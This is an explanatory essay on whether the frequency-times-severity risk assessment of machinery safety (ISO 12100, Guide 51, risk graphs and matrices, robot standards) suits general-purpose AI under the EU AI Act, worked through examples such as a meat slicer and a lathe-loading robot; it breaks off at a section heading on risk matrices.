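# Whether frequency-times-severity risk assessment from machinery safety fits general-purpose AI

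## What risk means in machinery safety, and how the definition reached AI rules

In machinery safety, a designer assesses risk by working out how a machine could injure people and how severe and probable each injury would be, then deciding what to change. The basic standard is ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Narrower standards under it cover either a single matter, such as guards or noise, or a particular kind of machine, such as industrial robots. In all of them, risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability.

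In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, with almost the same definition of risk as machinery safety. The Act covers robots, but it also covers models that write text and computer code, which have no moving parts and no fixed use. It is unclear how much of a method designed for machines still works for these models.

### The vocabulary, on a meat slicer

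In ISO 12100, a *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as the spinning blade of a delicatessen's electric slicer. The blade remains a hazard even when nobody is near. A *hazardous situation* begins when a person comes within reach, such as a shop assistant feeding in a ham or wiping the blade. A *hazardous event* is one that can cause harm, such as the assistant's hand slipping or a colleague switching on the motor during cleaning. *Harm* is the resulting cut. The standard defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and does not cover damage to property or the environment.

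*Severity* is how bad the harm is. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1999), a forerunner of the present standard, grades it as slight injury (which normally heals), serious injury (which normally does not), or death. Assessors also consider whether the machine could hurt one person or several.

*Probability* here means the probability of harm, not of a slip of the hand. The fullest account is in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, wrote for committees that draft safety standards. Under Guide 51, the probability of harm depends on people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once that event has begun. An assistant who uses a slicer all day has more exposure than one who uses it twice a week. A worn switch makes an unexpected start more likely,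 and a blade that gathers speed slowly leaves time to pull the hand away.

### The steps of ISO 12100

The designer starts by defining the machine's limits. These include its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use the designer did not intend but which can result from what ISO calls "readily predictable human behaviour". With the slicer, an obvious example is an assistant pushing the last piece of ham towards the blade with bare fingers because the holder is in the sink. The limits also cover space and time, such as the machine's range of movement and working life.

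Next the designer identifies the hazards and the hazardous situations that go with them. ISO/IEC Guide 51 extends this search to the whole life of a product, from installation through repair to disposal. This matters for the slicer because cleaning and sharpening bring hands closer to the blade than slicing does. For each situation, the designer then estimates the risk by assigning a severity and a probability, often using a table or a points score.

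After estimating the risk, the designer evaluates whether it is low enough. Guide 51 ties that judgement to "tolerable risk", the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. In this vocabulary, a machine can be safe and still have hazards, such as the sharp blade a slicer needs to cut.

If the risk is too high, the designer reduces it in a fixed order, first by changing the design, then by adding guards and protective devices, and last by providing warnings and instructions. ISO/IEC rank the measures this way because a built-in measure is likely to keep working, whereas guards fail or people bypass them, and users may not follow instructions. The designer then repeats the assessment, since a measure against one hazard can create another.

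ISO requires designers to assume that a hazard on a machine will eventually cause harm if nobody protects against it. The estimated probability of harm therefore helps them decide how much protection a blade needs, but they cannot leave it unguarded just because it has not injured anyone. ISO also notes that designers should ideally know how people use the machine and have its accident history and health records. Plenty of this information exists for slicers.

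### "Combination" and multiplication

ISO 12100 and Guide 51 both define risk as a "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm", but neither gives a formula for combining the two. In the 1999 ISO standard, risk "is a function of" the two elements, which also leaves the formula unspecified. The *Risk Lexicon* from OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, uses similar wording.

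Many people multiply all the same. Keyence's *Risk and Safety*, a page by a maker of sensors, quotes the Guide 51 definition and restates it at once as severity times probability. The product has a clear meaning. It is the *expected harm*, the average that would emerge over a very large number of repetitions:

expected harm = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

Where a machine can cause several different harms, the expected harms add up. Two invented slicers show how the formula behaves, with severity measured in lost working days:

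- Slicer A: a 0.5 probability per year of a cut that costs 2 days = 1 lost day per year.
- Slicer B: a 0.01 probability per year of an amputation that costs 100 days = 1 lost day per year.

Multiplying severity by probability gives the two machines equal risk. A designer who keeps severity and probability as a pair of separate values may well deal with slicer B first, because losing a finger is permanent. The standards fit the pair better. ISO describes risk estimation as "defining likely severity of harm and probability of its occurrence", with no further calculation, and ISO/IEC Guide 51 states that a tolerable level should cover both components of risk. Multiplication also requires a unit of severity, such as lost days, and grades such as "slight" and "serious" have none.

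Other industries multiply severity by likelihood less than their vocabulary suggests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety-critical industries express harm as severity times likelihood, but one of its own examples requires no multiplication. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The regulator has fixed the severity and set a ceiling on the probability.

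The same harm can look likely or unlikely depending on how the assessor defines the event, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. Suppose each slice of ham carries a one-in-a-million chance of a cut to the person using the slicer. A shop that cuts 500 slices a day, 300 days a year, has roughly a one-in-seven chance of an injury in a year. Across a thousand such shops, we would expect about 150 injuries a year. All three figures describe the same type of machine, so an assessor can make the risk look small by quoting only the first.

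An older definition gives some protection against this. In 1981, the engineers Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed that a statement of risk should have three parts: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Including the scenario at least lets a reader see what the probability refers to. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) presents their definition alongside Guide 51's as a basis for work on AI.

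### From Guide 51 to the AI Act

The definition dates back to at least the 1999 edition of Guide 51, which the *risk* entry (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, cites as its origin. ISO 12100 included it by 2010. The third edition of Guide 51 kept it in 2014 and names ISO 12100 as a standard on which manufacturers can base their own assessments.

The definition entered the AI Act late. When the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, the draft required risk management for high-risk AI systems without defining risk, so *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) had to borrow the Guide 51 definition to interpret it. The European Parliament added a definition on 14 June 2023. EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, lists it as Amendment 166 and shows no corresponding text from the Commission. Parliament also wanted a separate definition of "significant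 risk" that included the intensity and duration of the effects and the number of people affected. The final list of definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, omits "significant risk" but includes the definition of risk as point 2. Its wording differs from Guide 51 only in adding "the" before "combination" and "an" before "occurrence".

The amendment cites no standard, so the claim that its definition comes from Guide 51 is an inference from the wording. The inference is safe, although the definition may have reached the Act indirectly. Gasiola and colleagues point to a similar definition in a 2019 EU regulation on product rules, and trace the idea behind the Act's version to a technical approach to risk.

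The scope of risk changed on the way to the AI Act because the meaning of "harm" changed. In ISO 12100, harm means injury and damage to health, and Guide 51 adds damage to property and the environment. The AI Act's list of definitions does not include harm, but the Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and the right to a fair trial. An injury scale has no grade for an unfair trial. Some legal scholars consider it contradictory to measure the value of a fundamental right. Gasiola and colleagues disagree, and propose an assessment that looks at severity first and weighs it against the system's purpose. They also observe that the Commission has presented no specific method for calculating risk, and warn that letting companies choose their own could lead to "risk hacking", in which a provider picks whichever reading of probability, severity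 or their combination puts its system in a lighter category. The worry seems justified, since readings of the risk from a single slicer can differ widely.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse also passed from machinery safety into AI rules, where it became broader. The AI Act's definition covers interaction with other systems as well as foreseeable human behaviour. Parliament added the words "including other AI systems" to the part about interaction.

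ISO's *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, defines risk differently from Guide 51, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. The standard is for organisations of every kind. A slicer manufacturer who followed it would record as risks both the danger of a lawsuit and the chance that a rival's recall brings in new customers. An injury to the assistant's finger would matter in so far as it affected the manufacturer's objectives, which may include injuring nobody. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) draws the same contrast between the Act, which centres on the people AI affects, and ISO's general vocabulary of risk management, which centres on the organisation. Ziosi and colleagues take the general process from ISO 31000 for their review of AI risk management but prefer Guide 51 for its content, because they see protecting human life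 as the main objective.

According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an EU regulation in force since 27 July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until August 2028 to write these requirements, which will cover a camera system that stops the slicer when it detects a hand. ISO is also revising ISO 12100. The July 2026 draft, partly reproduced in Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), adds the "self-evolving behaviour" of AI to the text on hazard identification but leaves the definition of risk unchanged. Both changes concern AI inside machines that still have physical hazards, such as the slicer's blade.

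### General-purpose AI and the questions it raises

The European Commission page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems and applications. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The same model may help a pupil with algebra and, through another company's product, sort insurance claims.

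The Act also defines "systemic risk" for the most capable of these models. A systemic risk is specific to their high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale, and has a significant effect on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, security and the like. Since systemic risk is a kind of risk, the combination of probability and severity applies to it too. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives model developers more detailed guidance on assessing it.

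Three features of general-purpose AI may defeat the method, and each bears on a different part of it.

A risk assessment under ISO 12100 begins by setting the limits of the machine, which the designer of a slicer can do quickly. The uses of a general-purpose model cannot be listed in advance. Ziosi and colleagues note that a model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what systems others build around it. It is unclear whether a developer can define the limits of such a product well enough for the later steps of the assessment to be meaningful.

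The worst outcomes of general-purpose AI are rare or have never happened. The 1999 ISO standard for machinery safety recommends numerical methods particularly where the possible harm is severe and extensive, but states that these methods are only as good as the available data. The standard also forbids assessors to presume that risk is low because few accidents are on record. It is unclear what probability an assessor could assign to a catastrophe that has never happened.

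People who deliberately misuse a model adapt to its defences. A shop assistant who takes the guard off a meat slicer wants to finish the job and won't study a new guard for weaknesses, but someone who wants a model's help with a crime may study its safeguards in that way. A probability estimated before a safeguard is added may therefore not hold once the attacker has seen the safeguard.

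## How robot standards estimate risk

ISO 12100 requires designers to estimate risk but lets them choose the tool. A companion ISO report, ISO/TR 14121-2, describes several tools to help them choose; its current edition dates from 2012. According to ISO, the benefit of an assessment lies in "the discipline of the process rather than the precision of the results". ISO does not expect different teams to agree in detail about similar situations, and it would rather they spent their effort on reducing risk than on measuring it exactly.

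### A robot that feeds a lathe

*Risk Assessment in Safety of Machinery* (Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues, 2018) describes a case, Scenario S, in enough detail to try the risk estimation tools on it. A robot loads metal parts into a computer-controlled lathe and removes the finished parts. Twice in each eight-hour shift, a worker spends ten minutes changing the lathe's tools, standing in the path of the robot's arm while the robot is switched on and waiting. The robot runs on an ordinary industrial controller, not one built for safety functions. If the controller fails, it may send a start command, which would move the arm towards the worker at about 2 metres per second. The robot has warning lights and sounds, but the worker has his back to it and wears hearing protection. No past failures are on record. The possible harm is multiple fractures, concussion or death.

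As with the meat slicer, the assessor considers four elements: severity, exposure, the probability of the hazardous event and the possibility of avoidance.

Severity is hard to settle because almost any hazard can cause several different harms. ISO gives the example of a cut, which can kill if it turns septic or severs an artery, although death is a remote possibility. Always assuming death would overrate the risk, but assuming the most common outcome might underrate it. ISO suggests estimating the risk for a range of severities and using the highest result. In practice, assessors usually use the "worst credible" harm, meaning the worst that can realistically happen, which for the robot is death.

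Exposure is the worker's two visits per shift, and the hazardous event is the false start command. Avoidance depends on how fast the arm moves, whether the worker notices it, and whether the worker has room to step aside.

Estimating each element of risk separately helps the designer choose a remedy. A slower or weaker robot does less damage when it hits someone. Moving the tool-changing point outside the robot's reach reduces exposure, and a more reliable controller makes the robot less likely to start unexpectedly. An emergency stop mostly helps people avoid or limit the harm. ISO points out that guards do little or nothing to reduce severity. A fence keeps people away from the arm but doesn't reduce the force with which the arm would hit someone who got past it.

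### Four kinds of tool

A *risk matrix* is a table that combines a severity class and a probability class into a risk level. In ISO's example, severity runs from minor to catastrophic, probability from remote to very likely, and risk from negligible to high. The lathe robot could kill someone, so the severity is catastrophic, but the probability is less clear. ISO defines "likely" as "can occur" and "unlikely" as "not likely to occur", and a controller failure that nobody has yet seen fits both definitions. The risk is high if the assessor chooses "likely" and medium if they choose "unlikely". ISO acknowledges that assessors rarely have data to settle this and that their choice will be subjective, so it recommends brainstorming with people who know the machine.

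A *risk graph* is a decision tree with a fork for each element. The assessor picks a branch at each fork and ends at a risk index, which in ISO's example runs from 1 to 6. Extra branches quickly clutter the tree, so the classes have to be coarse. ISO's example has only two severity classes, slight and serious, and death falls under serious. Gauthier, Lambert and Chinniah (2012) point out in *Experimental Analysis of 31 Risk Estimation Tools Applied to Safety of Machinery* that the loss of a fingertip therefore counts the same as a death.

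With *numerical scoring*, the assessor scores each element of risk and combines the scores. ISO's example adds a severity score to a probability score. A total of 160 or more means high risk, and 120 to 159 means medium. In an earlier draft of the report, ISO (2006), catastrophic harm scores at least 100 for severity, and unlikely harm scores 30 to 69 for probability. If the assessor gives the robot 100 points for severity and considers the accident unlikely, the total can be anywhere from 130 to 169, so the risk may be medium or high depending on the score the assessor chooses for "unlikely". ISO warns that the numbers can give a false impression of accuracy.

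A *hybrid* tool combines two of these approaches. In ISO's example, the assessor scores exposure, the hazardous event and avoidance separately, adds up the points, and uses a matrix to combine the total with severity.

None of these four tools produces a probability in the mathematical sense. ISO did work through a fully quantified example in the 2006 draft, on a powered roof support in a coal mine. The accident requires that someone has left a girder in the support's path (probability 0.01), that a high-voltage cable is damaged (0.1) and that the air is explosive (0.1). Multiplying the three gives one in ten thousand:

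0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the conditions are independent. If the conditions might share a cause, ISO tells the assessor to set all but one of their probabilities to 1, which gives a more cautious estimate. The figure for the girder comes from a table of typical human error rates, so the assessor doesn't have to estimate it from scratch. By also estimating how often people are exposed, the assessor can calculate an annual frequency of harm and compare it with accident statistics.

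### The robot on the risk graph

On ISO's risk graph, an injury from the lathe robot counts as serious (S2). Avoidance counts as possible (A1) only if the moving parts travel slower than 0.25 metres per second and the worker can notice the danger and react. This arm moves at eight times that speed and the worker is facing away, so avoidance counts as impossible (A2).

The difficulty starts with exposure. ISO defines the two classes as follows:

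- F1: twice or less per shift, *or* less than 15 minutes in total per shift.
- F2: more than twice per shift, *or* more than 15 minutes in total per shift.

The worker goes in twice, which satisfies F1, and spends 20 minutes there in total, which satisfies F2. Someone who makes three visits of four minutes each also fits both classes. The overlap comes from using "or" in both definitions. Changing "or" to "and" in the definition of F1 would remove the overlap. The *Guide du processus de l'appréciation du risque* (2024), published by CNESST, Québec's workplace-safety regulator, has a third class of severity but still uses "or" in both classes of exposure.

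The probability of the hazardous event is also hard to classify. ISO describes low probability (O1) as mature technology that is proven and recognised in safety applications. An ordinary controller may be mature, but it is not recognised for safety. Medium probability (O2) requires a technical failure in the past two years or a mistake by a trained, experienced worker, and neither has occurred here. An assessor could defend O1 because nothing has gone wrong, or O2 because the controller is the wrong type for the job.

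The 2006 draft sets out where each path through the graph ends. For a serious injury that the worker cannot avoid, the results are:

| | O1: event has low probability | O2: event has medium probability |
|---|---|---|
| **F1: lower exposure** | 2 (lowest band) | 3 (medium band) |
| **F2: higher exposure** | 4 (medium band) | 5 (highest band) |

In the draft's example of a paper-trimming press, ISO treats an index of 2 or less as needing no further risk reduction. By that rule, two careful assessors could agree on every fact about the lathe robot, yet one could leave it as it is while the other put it among the most urgent cases in the factory.

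### The robot on the hybrid tool

In ISO's hybrid tool, the total is called the class, Cl, and is the sum of frequency (Fr), the probability of the hazardous event (Pr) and avoidance (Av):

Cl = Fr + Pr + Av

The worker enters the danger zone more than an hour but less than a day apart, which gives Fr = 5. ISO allows one point less if each visit lasts under ten minutes, but these visits last exactly ten. For Pr, a component that "can fail" scores 3. Avoidance is impossible, so Av = 5. The sum is:

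Cl = 5 + 3 + 5 = 13

Assessors could again disagree about the middle number. One who thinks a failure unlikely would choose 2, while one who reads the definitions literally might choose 5, the score for a component "not made for this application". The class could therefore be anything from 12 to 15. Because the possible harm is death, severity gets the top score of 4, and all these totals fall in the high-risk area of the matrix. ISO also tells assessors to make the worst credible assumption for each factor, which makes an optimistic score harder to justify.

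Gauthier, Lambert and Chinniah had already run both tools on Scenario S in their 2012 comparison of 31 tools. They converted every result to a percentage of the tool's highest level. The risk graph gave 33.3 per cent, an index of 2, and the hybrid tool gave 100 per cent. A serious injury cannot have an index of 2 under F2, so they must have classed the exposure as F1. Slides from the same project give class definitions for both tools that match ISO's (Chinniah, Gauthier and colleagues, *Expérimentation théorique avec des outils d'estimation du risque associé aux machines industrielles*).

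The scenario is almost certainly the same in both papers, because Gauthier and colleagues selected the four cases in their 2018 paper from the 20 in the earlier study, and each of the four letters has the same risk category in both. Scenario S was high risk when averaged over all 31 tools. The hybrid tool gave its top rating to 16 of the 20 situations, so this average does not make it the more accurate of the two tools.

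### What designers do with the result

A disputed index matters less if designers do not rely on it alone. ISO treats the risk estimate as one input to deciding when to stop reducing risk, alongside the law, working practices, technical limits and cost. It also warns designers not to focus so much on the highest risks that they miss simple ways to reduce lower ones.

In an example from CNESST, a worker feeds metal sheets into a hydraulic punch press and lowers the tool with a pedal. Stepping on the pedal at the wrong moment could crush the worker's hand. On CNESST's risk graph, this scores the maximum of 10. Replacing the pedal with a two-hand control, which lowers the tool only while both of the worker's hands are on the buttons, reduces the score to 8. The worker is still at the press as often as before, and the tool could still crush a hand, so only the probability of the event has changed.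 CNESST accepts the measure anyway because it satisfies the regulations. On its simpler two-parameter matrix, the same measure reduces the risk from "very high" to "moderate".

The estimates are still useful for comparing remedies on one machine. In the paper-press example, ISO starts with an index of 4 for the risk that a worker sets off the press with his hands beneath it. Training lowers the index to 3, though ISO advises against relying on training alone. A two-hand control with a reliable circuit lowers it to 2. Lowering the pressure before the press reaches the paper makes any injury slight, and adding a reliable pedal circuit to this brings the index to 1. A designer can use the graph to rank these remedies without assuming that an index of 4 is twice as bad as an index of 2.

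### How reliable the protection must be

The obvious protection for the lathe worker is a fence with a gate that stops the robot when opened. This stop is a *safety function*, a machine function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. If it fails, the worker walks in believing the robot has stopped. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, gives a way to decide how reliable such a function has to be.

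ISO 13849-1 uses another risk graph, with two choices each for severity, exposure and avoidance. The graph gives a required *performance level* from a to e, where e is the strictest. For slight injuries, the required level is a, b or c. For serious injuries, it is c if exposure is low and people can avoid the harm, d if only one of these is true, and e if neither is.

Each letter stands for a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave people without the protection. The last column converts this into years of continuous running:

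| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 in 1,000,000 to 3 in 1,000,000 | about 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |

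These are real frequencies, unlike the index on the other graph. Engineers can test many gate switches instead of watching one for a thousand years, then calculate the failure rate of the whole circuit. The calculation accounts for how often each component fails, whether a second channel takes over, how many faults the system detects by itself, and whether a single cause could disable both channels.

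The required level still rests on three either-or judgements. For the lathe robot, the injury is serious and the worker cannot avoid it, so the level is d under low exposure and e under high exposure. Level e allows only a tenth as many failures as level d. ISO 13849-1 defines the boundary between low and high exposure more clearly than ISO/TR 14121-2 does. An assessor may choose low exposure if the visits take up no more than one-twentieth of the operating time and occur no more than once every 15 minutes. The visits to the lathe robot take up 20 minutes of an eight-hour shift, or one twenty-fourth, so the required level is d.

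For many machines, the designer does not need to make this judgement. A committee that knows a type of machine well can estimate the risk once and write the required level into a standard. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, set level d as the normal requirement for a robot's safety functions. CNESST's two-hand control also requires level d, because a Canadian standard for presses sets it. Where no such standard exists, designers have to find the level themselves. The draft revision of ISO 12100 has an annex on how its risk assessment connects with ISO 13849-1, but it was still a draft in July 2026, so the 2010 edition remains the basis for this work.

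### What the new robot standard changed

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218 in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer delivers it, and Part 2 covers the installation around it. Under the ISO system, a standard for a particular kind of machine takes precedence over the general ones if they conflict. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition with the 2011 edition. Part 1 now defines 81 terms, up from 38. The new edition covers hazards from reasonably foreseeable misuse and distinguishes between classes of robot and types of collaborative task.

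The standard also gives more detail about what it does not cover. Part 1 excludes medical robots, service robots that interact with the public, consumer products and equipment for carrying people. It also excludes some settings, including nuclear facilities, explosive atmospheres and mobile platforms. Much of what Hartmann and colleagues call an expansion of the scope consists of exclusions. The committee has kept the standard manageable by limiting it to robots in ordinary factories.

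The biggest practical change concerns robots that share a workspace with people. Fences protect workers by keeping them away from robots, but a collaborative robot has no fence, and some contact is likely. In 2016, ISO covered this in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which limits the force and pressure of contact. Part 2 of the new edition incorporates some of this material.

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 depend on the part of the body. Researchers pressed a measuring device against 100 healthy adults, at 29 points on the body, until the volunteers felt pain. For the back and shoulders, the limit is 210 newtons if the robot traps the person and 420 newtons for a brief blow from which the person can recoil. To convert a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body as a spring and assumes that the energy of the collision goes into compressing it:

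½ μv² = F² / 2k

so the highest permitted speed is

v = F / √(μk)

Here F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ is the combined effective mass of the two colliding bodies, given by 1/μ = 1/m(person) + 1/m(robot). For the back, the specification gives a stiffness of 35,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. The lathe robot's mass is not part of Scenario S, but suppose that its arm and load have an effective mass of 100 kilograms. Then μ is about 28.6 kilograms, and

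v = 420 / √(28.6 × 35,000) ≈ 0.42 metres per second

At 2 metres per second, the arm would be moving at almost five times the allowed speed, and in this model it would hit the worker with a force of about 2,000 newtons. If it could pin him against the lathe, the lower force limit would apply.

Under this approach, the designer accepts that contact will happen and limits how much harm it can do, so the probability of a false start matters less. This works because people have similar bodies and researchers can measure how much force hurts them. The model is crude, and a sharp tool on the end of the arm can injure someone at a force that would be harmless from a padded surface. Even so, the force limit is based on measurements, unlike an assessor's choice between O1 and O2.

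The new edition also adds requirements for cybersecurity and protection against unauthorised access, which Hartmann and colleagues connect with the spread of networked robots. Someone who breaks into the lathe robot's controller could send the same start command as a fault. The four elements describe the consequences well enough, because the same arm hits the same worker at the same speed. They are much less helpful for estimating the probability, because ISO's classes for the hazardous event cover technical failures and mistakes by trained or untrained staff, but not intruders. An intruder may succeed on a controller that has never failed.

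### Robots among untrained people

Robots in homes and public places come under a different standard, ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers three kinds of personal care robots: mobile servants, devices that assist a person's movements, and robots that carry people. ISO drafted a revision that extends the standard to service robots more generally, including commercial ones.

ISO 13482 follows the basic procedure of ISO 12100, but the designer can assume less about the people exposed. A factory can train its workers and keep visitors out, while a robot in a home may meet a toddler, a dog or someone with a walking frame. The standard therefore requires the designer to consider people with different levels of knowledge and physical ability, as well as people and animals that move unexpectedly. This makes some of the risk classes used for factory machines difficult to apply. On ISO's risk graph,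 for example, the designer can rate avoidance as possible only if the exposed person is familiar with the risk, and the designer cannot assume that of a toddler.

ISO 13482 also treats a robot's own wrong decisions as a hazard. Suppose a servant robot mistakes a full cup of hot tea for an empty one and tips it over. The designer can make such mistakes rarer, perhaps with better sensors, or less harmful, perhaps by having the robot move every cup slowly and upright. For the second option, the designer needs to know what the robot might be carrying and what could happen if it gets this wrong, but does not need a good estimate of how often it will misjudge a cup.

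### Machines that change after sale

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and later corrected, will replace the 2006 machinery directive on 20 January 2027. It treats "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that changes through machine learning, much like other machine behaviour. The manufacturer must assess the hazards that could arise over the machine's life from the way it is meant to evolve, as far as they are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, whatever the machine learns.

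If a self-evolving system performs a safety function, the manufacturer must also have an independent body check it. For example, if the lathe had a camera system that recognised people, stopped the robot and kept learning in use, the manufacturer could not self-certify that system. The regulation also requires software-based safety systems to be able to record data on their safety-related decisions. These data must remain available for one year, solely to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine conforms to the rules.

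The regulation thus allows the behaviour to change but keeps the limits fixed. This is reasonable for a robot arm because engineers can restrict where it moves regardless of what its software has learned, for example by fitting a mechanical stop that prevents it from reaching the worker.

### What the method takes for granted

The worked example in ISO/TR 14121-2 shows how much a designer knows before estimating any risk. The machine is a vertical spindle moulder, which cuts profiles into wood with a rotating tool. ISO specifies its limits: one operator feeds the machine by hand, indoors, on a clear floor of at least 3 by 3 metres, and the machine has a working life of 20,000 hours. It also lists six foreseeable misuses, including cutting stone or metal, fitting unsuitable tools and letting untrained people operate the machine. The designer may have missed other misuses, but those would probably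 also involve someone putting an object against the spinning cutter.

Fixed limits make it possible to search for hazards systematically. The designer goes through each task in each part of the machine with a checklist from ISO 12100. ISO calls this the most important step in the assessment, because designers can only reduce risks that someone has identified. It also warns inexperienced teams not to treat the checklist as complete. None of the four tools makes up for a missed hazard, since each starts with a hazardous situation that the assessor has already described.

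The tools also assume that someone is within reach of the hazard and may suffer a sudden injury. Even on the moulding machine, this assumption does not fit noise, which damages hearing through the total dose over time. There is no single hazardous event to assign a probability to, and no moment when the operator could jump aside. For health and ergonomic risks, ISO's example therefore uses only severity and exposure, and enters the most cautious values for probability and avoidance. Exposure may be just as hard to apply to harm done through a general-purpose AI model. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write a convincing fraud, the victim may never have been near the chatbot, so F1 and F2 do not describe the victim's position.

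Finally, the method relies on experience with similar machines. For the spindle moulder, ISO could report that most accidents involve contact with the tool, usually after the wood kicks back or the tool snatches it. For the bagel slicer in the 2006 draft, the assessors searched an injury database and consulted five machine safety experts. ISO considered the database large enough to estimate injuries from a variety of work machines. The risk graph's probability classes depend on similar knowledge, since they refer to failures over the past two years or, in the draft, to accidents in the same plant over the past ten. When no failures or accidents are on record, as with the lathe robot, an assessor can easily take that as a reason to choose O1. ISO's 1999 standard forbade inferring a low probability from a small number of accidents, but the graph has no class for an event of unknown probability.

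## What mathematics shows about risk matrices and scores

A designer who uses ISO's matrix to decide which hazard to deal with first will put a hazard rated "high" ahead of one rated "medium". This only makes sense if the "high" hazard is the larger risk. Risk analysts test this by assuming that every hazard has a true probability and a true severity, multiplying the two, and checking whether the ratings rank the hazards in the same order as the products. The machinery standards never define risk as a product, so a defender of ISO's matrix could reject the test. But the main difficulty arises with any measure of risk in which greater severity can make up for lower probability.

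### Cox's three conditions

The best-known analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* by the risk analyst Tony Cox (2008), examines matrices with probability on one axis and severity on the other. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, and the cells are green for the lowest risks, red for the highest and yellow in between. Hazards of equal risk, meaning probability times severity, then lie on a curve. For instance, a probability of 0.4 with a severity of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.2, as does 0.25 with 0.8. The curve slopes downwards while the cell borders are horizontal and vertical, so the curve must cut through cells, and some equal risks will get different colours however fine the grid.

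Cox's minimum condition for a risk matrix, *weak consistency*, is that every hazard in a red cell must be a larger risk than every hazard in a green cell. Eight to Late's 2009 blog post, *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, explains that red and green cells therefore cannot share an edge. If they did, the equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge would pass into both cells, with part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it. Some green hazards would then be larger risks than some red ones.

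A red cell cannot be in the bottom row or the left column either, because those cells contain risks close to zero. In a 5×5 matrix, the cell for the lowest probabilities and highest severities includes a hazard with a probability of 0.001 and a severity of 0.9, so its risk is 0.0009. The green cell in the bottom-left corner includes a hazard with a probability and severity of 0.1, which has a higher risk of 0.01.

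Cox added two more conditions. *Betweenness* means that a small rise in probability and severity should not turn green directly into red. *Consistent colouring* means that equal risks should get the same colour as far as the grid allows, with exceptions only in the yellow cells. Taken together, the conditions force the whole left column and bottom row to be green, and keep red out of the second column and the second row. A three-coloured matrix with four equal classes on each axis can only look like this:

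| Probability | Severity 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.75–1** | green | yellow | red | red |
| **0.5–0.75** | green | yellow | red | red |
| **0.25–0.5** | green | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| **0–0.25** | green | green | green | green |

Many matrices in use don't follow the colouring that Cox's theorem requires. ISO's own example gives the top rating to a very likely harm of moderate severity, though Cox's theorem allows no red in that column. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel reviewed 30 papers from the oil and gas industry that recommended matrices. Most of them had inconsistent colours, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary in a petroleum engineering magazine.

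*Risk matrices* (Pickering and Cowley, 2010) gives a typical 5×5 matrix from workplace safety that rates every rare catastrophe "high", so an assessor who followed it would take precautions against meteorites. The matrix can also rate the smaller of two risks higher. It rates a hazard with a probability of 0.1 and a severity of 0.5 "medium" and one with a probability of 0.05 and a severity of 0.65 "high", although multiplying probability by severity gives a risk of 0.05 for the first and about 0.03 for the second.

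Cox's colouring solves the meteorite problem but hides differences between rare and common disasters. The bottom row of the table above covers every probability from 0 to 0.25, so the worst possible harm is green whether its probability is one in a billion or one in five. A matrix with equal classes is therefore little help in assessing rare disasters, even if it satisfies all three conditions.

Such a matrix also leaves most pairs of hazards unranked. Only a red and a green rating settle for certain which of two risks is larger, since yellow cells overlap with the others. Pickering and Cowley cite Cox's figure for a 5×5 matrix with 3 red and 17 green cells, assuming that hazards fall anywhere on it with equal chance:

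3/25 × 17/25 ≈ 0.08

The chance that the first hazard is red and the second green is about 8 per cent. Since the hazards could equally come in the opposite order, the chance that a pair can be ranked with certainty should be double that, or about 16 per cent. With either figure, the matrix cannot guarantee the order of most pairs.

A practitioner may reply that nobody needs to rank every pair. In *Yet another article about risk matrices*, a defence of the method, security risk consultant Talbot (2023) argues that an organisation should group its risks into a list of 20 or 30, and that dealing properly with the top ten usually takes care of most of the rest. Real hazards are also unlikely to be spread evenly across the grid. Both points make the 16 per cent less important, but Talbot's advice works only if the matrix puts the right ten risks at the top.

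### When a matrix does worse than a coin

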